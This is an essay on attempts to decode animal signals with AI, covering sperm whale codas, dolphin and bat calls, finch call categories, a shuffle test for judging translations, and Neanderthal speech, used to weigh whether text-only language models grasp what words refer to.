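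Gero also works with Project CETI, which was set up to translate sperm whale communication using AI. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and other researchers on the project analysed 8,719 codas and found more structure than biologists had recognised. Each coda has a rhythm, the relative spacing of its clicks, and a tempo, its overall length. For example, clicks at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 seconds have the same rhythm as clicks at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 seconds, but a faster tempo. Whales also gradually stretch or shorten a coda over several repetitions, often in step with a partner, and sometimes add an extra click.

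The researchers counted 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, and found 143 combinations of the four features that the whales used often. Biologists had previously sorted the same clan's codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues called this system a "phonetic alphabet". The comparison is fair if it means that whales build many signals from a few features, as people build many words from a few sounds. But it doesn't show that the signals are words, and the researchers didn't assign a meaning to any combination.

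Gašper Beguš, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, found another kind of structure in the clicks themselves. His team trained a network to imitate codas and then examined which properties of the sound it had learned to control. According to OpenAI's summary of a talk he gave, this helped reveal patterns in the clicks' frequencies that resemble vowels. People make "ah" and "ee" by strengthening different frequencies of the voice. The whales' codas seem to differ in a similar way, falling into two main kinds that Beguš calls the a-coda and the i-coda.

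The whales' vowels resemble human vowels acoustically. In English, changing the vowel turns "bat" into "bit", and speakers react to the two words differently. To show that the whales' vowels matter in this way, researchers would need evidence that whales respond differently when only the vowel changes.

Project CETI has also built WhAM, a model that produces codas. Orr Paradise and colleagues, who presented it in 2025, took a model of music and trained it further on about 10,000 recorded codas. WhAM can turn almost any sound into something like a whale's version of it. The numbers inside the model also help to identify a coda's rhythm, its vowel and the social group it came from, which are all facts about the coda's form or about who made it.

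A model can generate a realistic whale coda that no one understands. Yossi Yovel, a neuroecologist at Tel Aviv University, and his group trained a model on thousands of recorded bat calls and used it to generate a new sequence, as Advanced Science News' *Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* reports. But Yovel and Rechavi (2023), in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, warn that it is very hard to tell what situation a generated call belongs to. Researchers who played one to animals might not know what they were communicating.

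Another problem is that models so far have very little whale "text" to learn from. Sharma's 8,719 codas are about as many as the characters in all the surviving Linear A, while language models learn from trillions of words. Biologists can, however, keep recording whales.

Statistical patterns like those of human language aren't evidence of meaning either. In human languages, a few words are extremely common and most are rare, and their frequencies follow a fairly regular pattern. Researchers have found similar patterns in the songs of humpback whales and finches. BFHU's *Do Birds Learn Like Babies?* (2026) describes the work on finches by Simon Kirby, Inbal Arnon and colleagues, who attribute these patterns to the way each generation learns its songs from the last. If they are right, a song can have the statistics of a language without any of its parts referring to anything.

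### Dolphins, mice and models of many species

DolphinGemma, which Google announced in 2025, is the closest animal counterpart to a text-only model. Its developers worked with the Wild Dolphin Project, whose researchers have recorded spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. Software turns the recordings into tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token without any information about what the dolphins were doing.

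The Wild Dolphin Project has a separate system that works more like Alex's lessons. Its underwater computers play invented whistles that stand for things dolphins like to play with, such as seaweed and scarves. Two divers pass an object back and forth while playing its whistle, hoping that a dolphin will copy the whistle to ask for the object. If one did, the divers would know what it was asking for because they had chosen what the whistle refers to.

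Other researchers start from whistles the dolphins already use. Each bottlenose dolphin has a signature whistle that works rather like a name. Laela Sayigh and her team went through more than a thousand hours of recordings and found that about half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins were not signature whistles. BBC Science Focus' *Scientists have almost cracked the secret language of animals* reports that they identified 20 new whistles, each used by several dolphins, suggesting a shared function. The article's title seems premature, because Sayigh still had to turn to playback to find out what that function was.

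A 2026 study of wild African striped mice followed the same order. Researchers used AI to sort the calls into seven types, which carry information about the caller's identity and location. Dallas Express' *Can AI Reveal What Wild Animals Are Saying?* reports that the mice became more watchful when researchers played them familiar calls. In both cases, the recordings helped researchers decide which sounds to test, and the animals' responses were the evidence for what the sounds did.

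The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that develops AI for studying animals, has built NatureLM-audio, a model that covers many species. It was trained on human speech, music and animal sounds, and people can ask it questions about a recording in ordinary language. It can identify thousands of species, and does better than chance even on some species that were missing from its training data. That is very useful to a biologist with a year of recordings to review, but identifying the species that made a sound doesn't translate the sound. Katie Zacarian of the Earth Species Project told Nautilus that it would never produce a Rosetta Stone for all species. She compares the technology to a microscope or telescope, which lets people notice things they would otherwise miss.

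### When calls that sound alike mean different things

Much of this work begins by grouping calls that sound alike. Yovel questions this step in *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026), arguing that calls a computer classes as similar may not sound alike to the animals. Even calls that do sound alike to them may have different effects.

Zebra finches provide good evidence for his point. These small Australian songbirds have about 11 types of call, including calls to beg for food, warn of danger and keep in touch. Julie Elie and her colleagues at Berkeley trained finches to tell the types apart by rewarding them for picking out one type. Greenwood (2026) reports in *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* that the finches confused calls with similar meanings more often than calls that merely sounded alike. Elie takes this as evidence that the birds have a mental representation of what the calls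 mean.

By contrast, an algorithm that had only the sounds couldn't always tell distress calls from aggressive ones, according to *Will humans one day talk to animals?* (Cameron, 2026). A finch that made this mistake might approach a bird that was about to peck it. The finches' errors show that the birds sort calls by something beyond acoustic similarity, but they don't show exactly what the birds understand. The "meaning" here could be only the situation a bird has learned to expect.

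In a September 2026 paper in *Current Biology*, *The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI*, Mor Taub, Inbal Arnon, Yovel and colleagues tested the same assumption. Nobody knows how most animals' calls should be sorted, so researchers can't check whether software has sorted them correctly. The team therefore used sounds that toddlers who couldn't yet talk had made when they were distressed, calling for a parent, or asking for food. Adults have at least some idea of how the intended listeners understand such sounds.

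*היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?* ("Hey bat, what did you just say?"), a 2026 article in the Israeli science magazine Hayadan, describes how researchers sorted the recordings with a standard acoustic method and two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech. Both networks did better than the standard method, but their groups didn't consistently match the three situations. They sometimes put sounds with different purposes together or separated sounds with the same purpose. They also missed the growing urgency in a series of calls, which people hear easily.

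The sample was small, and *Hayadan* stresses that the result doesn't prove AI can never decode animal calls. But it is a strong reason not to treat a group of similar sounds as a word. If software can't reliably sort children's sounds, even after learning from human speech, there is little reason to trust its groupings of bat calls unless someone tests them on bats.

The result is weaker evidence against the idea that meaning can come from patterns, because the networks used the wrong kind of pattern. "Coffee" looks much more like "toffee" than like "tea", but a language model places it near "tea" because the two words appear in similar contexts. The equivalent for toddlers would be to study which sounds follow which over many hours, along with what the parents say in reply.

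Before looking for patterns in animal signals, researchers have to decide which sounds count as the same signal. In text this is already settled, since every copy of "coffee" has the same letters. With whales, researchers have to decide whether two codas with slightly different tempos are two words or one word said faster. A wrong decision affects all the statistics that follow, and the finches' errors suggest that the best way to decide is to test which sounds the animals treat as alike.

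### Judging a translation by whether its order makes sense

Playing recordings to animals can harm them. Paradise and colleagues point out that male sperm whales have cut dives short and gathered when they heard recordings of killer whales, and that song sparrows exposed to the sounds of predators for long periods raised about 40% fewer young. Their shuffle test is partly an attempt to avoid such harm. It checks whether a translation makes more sense in its true order than in a scrambled one.

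They illustrate it with two imaginary conversations. In the first, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive, she replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale objects that it was fifty. Anyone could put these lines in order. In the second, cows keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?", so even a perfect translation would score no better than chance.

A translated conversation with three turns can be arranged in six orders, one true and five scrambled. If a judge finds the true order more natural than four of the five scrambled ones, the translation scores 0.8. Six turns already allow 720 orders, so the researchers compared the true order with ten random ones. They made each comparison twice, with the options swapped, because language models sometimes favour the first option.

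The test needs a judge that is good at spotting the right order. On ordinary, untranslated English articles, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 96% of the time and the much older GPT-3.5 only 61%, so the researchers used GPT-5 as the judge.

The researchers had no whale translations to test, so they used human languages. Fifteen language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little available text, one paragraph at a time. GPT-4 then graded each translation by comparing it with the English version of the article. The researchers checked whether the shuffle score, which is calculated without the English version, agreed with these grades. They repeated the experiment with ten invented languages that GPT-5 had designed to be very unlike human ones.

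| What the researchers compared | Correlation, Wikipedia articles | Correlation, invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of the languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The shuffle test works well for comparing translators' average quality, but it is less reliable for a single text. Across all 1,500 article-translator pairs, the correlation was 0.54. Noise may partly explain why it wasn't higher, since the English articles weren't exact translations of the originals.

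None of these translators had to decipher an unknown language. The models had probably seen some text in the Wikipedia languages, and for the invented languages they received a full description of the language and its speakers' culture. The results show that the test can rank systems that already have a way of translating, but not that it could identify the first correct translation of whale signals.

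A translator could also score well without translating correctly. Paradise and colleagues give the example of messages whose parts begin with rising numbers. A translator that got only the numbers right would reveal the correct order, though anyone who read the output would notice the flaw. The flaw would be harder to spot if, for example, the background noise on a recording grew as a boat approached. A translator might turn clicks with little background noise into greetings and clicks with more into farewells. Its conversations would make sense only in the correct order, but the translations would reflect the engine noise rather than the meaning of the clicks.

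This risk would grow if researchers used the score to train translators, which Paradise and colleagues hope will be possible. They calculate that learning from recordings could be much cheaper than learning from experiments. If, for illustration, one recording costs 1/2,400 as much as one experiment, spending a quarter of the budget on recordings will almost certainly bring a learner within about 0.05 of the best score that experiments could achieve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee applies only to the score, so if a false translation can score highly, training may produce that translation.

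Paradise and colleagues accept that the test may not work for simple animal signals. In that case, they suggest checking translations against other observations, such as where the animals were and whether they were feeding. A translator that produced "let's dive" just before whales dived would be much more convincing than one that only produced a coherent story.

The Coller Dolittle Challenge, a competition for progress in communicating with animals, sets a higher standard for its grand prize. The winners must achieve two-way communication in which the animal responds as it would to its own kind, without recognising that it is dealing with people (Klein, 2026, *Researchers race to crack the code of animal communication with AI*). That would rule out another Clever Hans, but an animal can still respond normally to a recording that the person playing it has misunderstood.

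### Wittgenstein's lion and Nagel's bat

A famous argument from Wittgenstein suggests that even a perfect record of an animal's signals might not be enough to translate them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He had just described a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with completely strange traditions but still can't understand its people.

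The argument follows from Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use. Someone who had never seen anything built might know that "slab" refers to a piece of stone and still not know what to do when a builder shouts "Slab!" If a lion's words belonged to activities that people don't share, an accurate word-for-word English translation could leave us just as puzzled.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argues that a scientific description, which anyone can understand whatever senses they have, leaves out what a bat experiences. Most bats find their way by making sounds and listening to the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth, but Nagel says this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

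We may still be able to learn what a bat's calls are about even if Nagel is right that no translation could give us its experience of echoes, just as a person born blind can talk about red. In 2016, for example, Yovel's group analysed about 15,000 calls from Egyptian fruit bats, using video to see what the bats were doing. Most of the calls came from squabbles. Software identified the caller about 71% of the time, and identified whether the bats were arguing over food, a sleeping place, a perch or an unwanted mating attempt 61% of the time.

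A bat's senses still matter to translation, because they determine which differences between calls the bat can hear. Researchers can investigate this without sharing the animal's experience. Elie's team, for example, learned which calls zebra finches treat as similar by watching the birds' mistakes.

The usual reply to Wittgenstein is that people and lions have much in common. Both eat, sleep, raise young and defend themselves. Sperm whales have very different senses from ours and spend much of their lives in the dark, but they also nurse their calves, live in families, hunt for food and try to avoid killer whales. Whales and people therefore have some common ground, in the sense used in Goldwasser and colleagues' theory.

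*Dogs' reactions to motivations and emotions in conspecific and heterospecific vocalizations* explains that land vertebrates, including humans, inherited similar ways of producing sound and similar brain circuits for emotion. People can often tell whether a pig or an ape sounds content or upset, though in other studies they failed with unfamiliar or distantly related species. The University of Copenhagen's *AI Unlocks the Emotional Language of Animals* describes an AI model that also separated positive from negative calls, in seven hoofed species including pigs and cattle. The researchers could train it because they knew which situations the calls came from.

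Some animals learn to understand another species' calls without the help of software. In West African forests, Diana monkeys give different alarms for eagles and leopards. Hornbills living nearby respond to the eagle alarm, because the same eagles hunt them, but they largely ignore the leopard alarm. The birds can understand the eagle alarm because they share that predator with the monkeys and have learned which sound goes with it, and they don't need to live as monkeys do.

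In northern Mozambique, honey hunters make a special trill followed by a grunt to attract the greater honeyguide, a wild bird that leads them to bees' nests. The hunters take the honey and the bird eats the wax. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported that this call raised the chance of finding a nest on a search from about 17% to 54%. The hunter and the bird need little agreement beyond the call because both want to get into the nest.

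This is a good answer to the claim that people could never understand any animal's signals, though Wittgenstein was imagining a lion with a whole language, and a shared interest in food wouldn't be enough to understand everything it said. The argument gives weaker support for translating animals from recordings alone. The hornbill has seen eagles and the honey hunter can see the bees, but a model trained only on codas has no access to the squid and killer whales that people and whales both know about. It could use that shared knowledge only if the patterns in the codas reflected it. If whales use codas mainly to show who they are and to stay together, even a perfect translation might contain little else.

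## Neanderthal speech, and how the comparisons apply to language models

Neanderthals had far more in common with us than sperm whales do. They lived in Europe and Asia until about 40,000 years ago, hunted large animals and had children with our ancestors. Suppose someone had hidden a recorder among a group of Neanderthals for years and transcribed everything they said, with a symbol for each speech sound. The transcript has no pictures, dictionary or notes on what anyone was doing, and no speaker is left to ask.

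No record of Neanderthal speech exists, because the last Neanderthals died tens of thousands of years before anyone could write. But an imagined record avoids two of the obstacles in the real cases. Neanderthals were nearly human, unlike whales, and the record could contain far more text than survives in Linear A.

### Whether Neanderthals had language

The transcript would be useful only if Neanderthals had language. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals spoke much as we do, and that the ancestor we share with them already had something like modern language about half a million years ago. They think Neanderthals had a vocabulary built from separate speech sounds, ways of combining words, and conventions for using them. They call the evidence "necessarily circumstantial". It includes skilled toolmaking, interbreeding with modern humans, and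 the gene FOXP2, which can cause speech and language disorders when it mutates. Neanderthals had the same two changes to this gene's protein that distinguish humans from other apes. A stretch of DNA that helps regulate the gene usually differs between Neanderthals and modern humans, but about 10% of copies in present-day Africans are the Neanderthal type, so that type doesn't prevent speech.

In June 2026, Daily Galaxy's *Neanderthals Were Once Thought to Communicate with Grunts* presented this paper as a new review, although it was thirteen years old. The two researchers had already updated it in *Neanderthal language revisited* (2018). They accepted that new genetic data pointed to some cognitive differences between Neanderthals and modern humans, but kept their main claim.

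Their best-known opponents include the linguists Noam Chomsky and Derek Bickerton. Chomsky holds that language began in our species alone, when a change in one individual's brain made it possible to combine concepts without limit. Another opponent, Philip Lieberman, reconstructed a Neanderthal's vocal tract and concluded that it couldn't produce the full range of human vowels. Other researchers dispute the reconstruction, and having fewer vowels would hardly rule out language, since some living languages have only three. According to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, most researchers have long thought that Neanderthals probably had some form of language.

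Neanderthals' ears seem to have been suited to speech. Mercedes Conde-Valverde and her team used scans of five Neanderthal skulls to model how sound travelled through the ear. The range of frequencies Neanderthals could hear well was about as wide as ours, and included the high frequencies that distinguish consonants such as "t" and "s". Conde-Valverde concluded that their communication was as complex and efficient as modern speech. Scientific American's *Neandertals Probably Perceived Speech Quite Well* calls the study only a hint that they spoke. This more cautious reading is better, because the ability to tell many sounds apart doesn't show that the sounds were words.

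The newest evidence is genetic. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, studied stretches of DNA that changed quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from Neanderthals. These regions make up less than 0.1% of the genome. The researchers used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, to predict how well 350 children could repeat sentences. Variants elsewhere in the genome explained 3.7% of the differences between the children, and adding the variants in these regions raised this to 7.7%. The same regions didn't predict the children's nonverbal intelligence.

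The team then calculated scores for eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans, a closely related group. On the fast-changing regions, their scores averaged 0.91 standard deviations above the mean, higher than those of people today. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Neanderthals Have Language?*, Jacob Michaelson, one of the researchers, says that such findings make the old question of whether Neanderthals even spoke "very hard to sustain."

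The paper is more careful, because polygenic scores can mislead when researchers apply them to a different population. On the rest of the genome, the same ten individuals averaged about three standard deviations below the mean, which taken literally would make them very poor at general reasoning. Anyone who trusts the first number needs a reason to reject the second. The scores also predict which children, among those who can talk, will repeat a sentence best, not whether a species can talk at all. Dan Dediu himself told Discover Magazine, in *Could Neanderthals Speak?*, that the genetics of speech and language is poorly understood.

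The age of these regions is better evidence than the scores. If DNA that matters for language changed before the two lineages split, Neanderthals probably inherited the changes too. But they may have lacked something else that our languages need. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) treats language as a combination of several capacities, each with its own evolutionary history, so Neanderthals could have had most of them but not all.

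### How different their language may have been

The archaeologist Steven Mithen, in *This is what a Neanderthal conversation would have sounded like*, argues that Neanderthals didn't use metaphor. He thinks they had grammar and several kinds of word, including iconic words, which sound like what they stand for, as "plop" does, and arbitrary ones, like "dog". But he argues that their brains kept ideas about animals, people and tools largely separate, so they couldn't use one to talk about another, as we do when we call a vain colleague a peacock. He thinks they therefore lacked most abstract words, since these tend to grow out of metaphors.

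Mithen's evidence is that Neanderthals made little technical progress in hundreds of thousands of years and didn't design weapons for particular kinds of prey. He says they were often injured while hunting at close range, which they could have avoided by throwing their spears. However, Dediu and Levinson say that even earlier humans probably made javelins. In The Conversation, Mithen also cites a digital reconstruction of a Neanderthal brain, made by reshaping a modern one to fit a cast of the skull. The reconstructed brain has more room for vision than ours and a smaller cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps with fluent speech. A smaller cerebellum doesn't show that Neanderthals lacked metaphor, so this idea is best treated as an interesting guess.

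Cerrito, van Schaik and colleagues, in *Pleistocene origins of cultural and linguistic diversification*, accept that Neanderthals had a language-like system but question whether outsiders could have learned it. Human languages change constantly, partly because people use speech to mark which group they belong to. Yet the changes stay within limits that every human brain can handle, so a baby born anywhere can grow up speaking any language. They suspect that this combination of constant change and learnability arose with group identity, and they find little sign of group identity among Neanderthals. Modern humans in Europe left thousands of beads and other ornaments in 10,000 years, whereas more than 200,000 years of Neanderthal remains have yielded fewer than ten. Genetic evidence also suggests that one group in France lived apart from its neighbours for about 50,000 years. Isolated groups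 like this might have developed systems that other groups would have found hard to learn.

If so, a reader of the transcript couldn't assume that its grammar worked like that of any known language. But the argument relies heavily on beads. People can also show which group they belong to by their hairstyles or accents, and neither would have survived.

Some linguists have looked for traces of Neanderthal speech in living languages, reasoning that humans and Neanderthals who had children together probably talked. *How to speak Neanderthal* (2014), by Sean Roberts, Dan Dediu and Scott Moisik, describes a program that could tell African languages from others with over 90% accuracy. The program needed many features to do this, so it is hard to say what caused the difference, and contact with Neanderthals is only one possible cause. Roberts and his colleagues say they are nowhere near compiling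 a Neanderthal dictionary. Even a real trace would probably be a grammatical pattern, so a reader of the transcript couldn't learn from it what any word referred to.

### Which words a reader might recover

If Dediu and Levinson are roughly right, a reader who knows English and some archaeology would know much of what Neanderthals had to talk about. Neanderthals flaked stone, cut wood and joined the two with resin and fibres, so three or four words that often appeared together might be the words for these materials. English and the Neanderthal language would also have plenty of common ground, in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense.

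Nobody can test how far this would go, but the results on translation and decipherment suggest some rough estimates.

| Kind of word | Clue in the transcript | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not", "and" | Very common, and used with almost every subject | Good, if their grammar was like ours |
| "Eat", "sleep", "mother" | Linked to many other words in ways that are much the same for all people | Fairly good |
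| "Night", "winter" | Come and go in a regular cycle, if the transcript is in order | Fairly good |
| "Stone", "resin", "spear" | Occur together when people make tools | Moderate |
| One kind of tree or bird | Almost the same pattern as other kinds | Poor |
| Names of people and places | Recognisable as names, but match no known name | Very poor |
| "This", "there" | Recognisable as pointing words, but the gesture is missing | Good for the word, very poor for what it picked out each time |

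The decipherers of Linear B started from place names such as Knossos, and nothing like that survives for Neanderthals. Iconic words might partly make up for this. Mithen says that languages worldwide tend to use short words with vowels like the one in "bee" for small, quick things, and longer words with deeper vowels for big ones. If Neanderthals did the same, the sound of a word would be weak evidence of what it referred to. This is a small exception to the rule that form alone carries no information about the world. But a reader can use this evidence only by knowing how the symbols sound, so it would not help a model that received each word as an arbitrary code number.

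If Mithen is right that Neanderthals did not use metaphor, they would have used their word for a bird only for the bird. That would make its pattern in text easier to interpret than that of an English word like "peacock", which can also describe a colleague. But their language would also have lacked abstract words, whose meaning depends most on other words, as Piantadosi and Hill argue about "justice". This would make it harder to learn from text, because most of its words would be for things people could see and touch, and the referents of those words are the hardest part of meaning to get from text.

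The transcript would also be harder to learn from than the same amount of English writing, because writers explain things to readers who aren't there. People sitting around a fire don't need to say that the meat is on the left or that mammoths are hairy when everyone can see the meat and has seen a mammoth. If a Neanderthal child asked what something was, someone would probably have answered and pointed, but the transcript wouldn't include the pointing.

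The transcript also couldn't be as large as a language model's training data. Mithen says that people today speak about 16,000 words a day on average. At that rate, a band of 20 would produce 320,000 words a day, or about 117 million a year. Recording a trillion words would take more than 8,000 years, and by then the language would probably have changed beyond recognition. Adding recordings from other bands wouldn't solve the problem, because Mithen thinks Neanderthals lived in such small communities that they had many languages. Still, one year of talk would be far more text than survives of any undeciphered script.

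### Translating the transcript and knowing what it is about

Two questions about the transcript are easy to confuse. The first is whether people could translate it, perhaps with a model that had also learned English. The second is whether a model trained on the transcript alone would know what its words referred to.

Say the transcript contains the word "moru", for something people drink, carry and fall into. An English-speaking reader notices that it is used like "water" and writes down "water". The reader knows what "moru" refers to because they have known since childhood what water is. A model trained only on the transcript could learn the same facts about how "moru" is used, but it has no other word to match it with and has never come across any water. So people might be able to translate the whole transcript, because they already know a language tied to the world, while the model still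 didn't know what any of the words referred to.

Failing to translate doesn't settle the second question either, since a Minoan who spoke only Minoan knew what the words meant but couldn't have translated them into English. Adkins says that a model fluent in Minoan still couldn't translate it, "because fluency and meaning aren't the same thing here", but that inability wouldn't show that the model didn't know what the words meant.

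A successful translation would still show that the patterns in the transcript were enough to pick out water from everything else the reader knew about. Bender and Koller would then have to replace their claim that form carries too little information with the claim that the model has nothing to apply the information to, which is much closer to Michael's view that the octopus does most of its learning underwater.

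Externalists would ask a third question, whether the model's words refer to anything. They could say that its "moru" refers to water because Neanderthals used the word for water, even if nobody alive could find this out. But the case is weaker than it is for English, because the Neanderthal model would be the only user of its language. Mandelkern and Linzen think much depends on whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words, and an English chatbot at least talks with people who can correct it.

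### Four learners compared

The table compares the transcript with two real decipherments and with a text-only model learning English. In the first three columns, the learner is a person, with or without software.

| | Undeciphered script (Linear A) | Neanderthal transcript (imagined) | Sperm whale calls | Text-only model learning English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and senses shared with the speakers | Yes | Nearly all | Few, though both are mammals | None |
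| A language the learner already knows | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Anchors | Numbers, pictures, and sounds from Linear B | None, except perhaps iconic words | Researchers can see who is calling and when | None outside the text |
| Interaction with speakers | None | None | Possible, by playing recordings | None while it learns from text |
| Amount of data | About 7,500 characters | About 117 million words a year from a band of 20 | Thousands of analysed codas, and growing | Often trillions of words |

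The model is worse off than the human learners in nearly every row, and far better off in the last. Much of the debate is about whether the last row can make up for the others. We can't settle that from the first three columns, because the learner in each already speaks a language. Harnad drew the same distinction between learning Chinese from a dictionary as a second language and learning it that way as a first language.

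Linear A is the sceptics' best example, but so little of it survives that scholars might have failed to decipher it even if a text's structure could in principle reveal all of its meaning. Externalists can also cite the script, because KU-RO presumably meant "total" to the scribe who wrote it, and the tablet still recorded a total during the thousands of years when nobody could read it.

The Neanderthal transcript suits people who think meaning lies in relations between words, because there is a lot of text and we can partly imagine the speakers' lives. A sceptic can reply that every translated word would get its referent from English. A larger problem is that nobody can carry out the experiment, so it can show what each position implies but can't provide evidence for any of them.

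The comparison with whale calls is unfair to language models. Patterns in recordings have revealed little about what the calls mean, which seems to favour the sceptics again, but English text is already divided into words, and people certainly use those words to refer to things. A model trained on sperm whale codas could refer to things only to the extent that the codas do, which may be very little.

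### Aliens who have read everything

In *Are Language Models Models?* (2026), the linguist Philip Resnik reverses the situation by imagining two aliens who learn human language. He calls them Abbot and Costello, after the aliens in the film *Arrival*. They come to Earth after billions of years of separate evolution, and within a year they have absorbed nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists. They also let scientists examine their brains freely. Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find the same mechanisms in their heads as in ours.

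Resnik uses the aliens to discuss how language is processed, not to argue about reference. He is answering a paper by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who think language models can serve as model systems for studying human language, much as mice do in medicine. They argue partly that hard problems tend to push different systems towards similar solutions. Resnik replies that this often doesn't happen. Sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields while dolphins listen for echoes. Medical researchers choose mice to study tumours because they already know that mice and people share the relevant biology. Resnik thinks nobody has comparable evidence about language models, and that people are relying on an "argument from amazingness" instead.

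In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald accept the thought experiment but draw the opposite lesson. If dolphin scientists had some sharks whose brains were easy to examine, they would learn a lot about catching prey, even if the sharks did it differently. They might discover that something they had thought essential to it wasn't. Futrell and Mahowald also expect more similarity between language models and humans than Resnik does, partly because researchers have already found in the models some of the structures that linguists describe, such as phrases nested inside phrases.

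Both sides can be right about this. Scientists could learn a great deal from Abbot and Costello, but they couldn't assume that a mechanism they found in an alien brain was also in a human one. Resnik thinks language models are useful tools for research, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how much similarity to expect.

The aliens are relevant to meaning, though Resnik doesn't use them that way. Most people would probably accept that Abbot and Costello understood English, even if their brains worked nothing like ours. If so, an inhuman mechanism isn't enough to show that a language model lacks understanding. A humanlike mechanism wouldn't show that the model understands, either, at least for someone who thinks understanding requires contact with the world.

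But Abbot and Costello have that contact, because they are on Earth and can go and find a coconut when they read about one. To make them more like a text-only model, we would have to leave them at home and send them only the text. They would then be like scholars with the Neanderthal transcript, but with far more to read and much less in common with the writers. They could probably work out our numbers, and perhaps hydrogen. They might eventually decide that a coconut was a hard thing that grows and that people eat, and compare it with whatever grows on their planet.

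A text-only model can't make even that comparison, because it has no planet of its own and no earlier language in which to say what a coconut is like.
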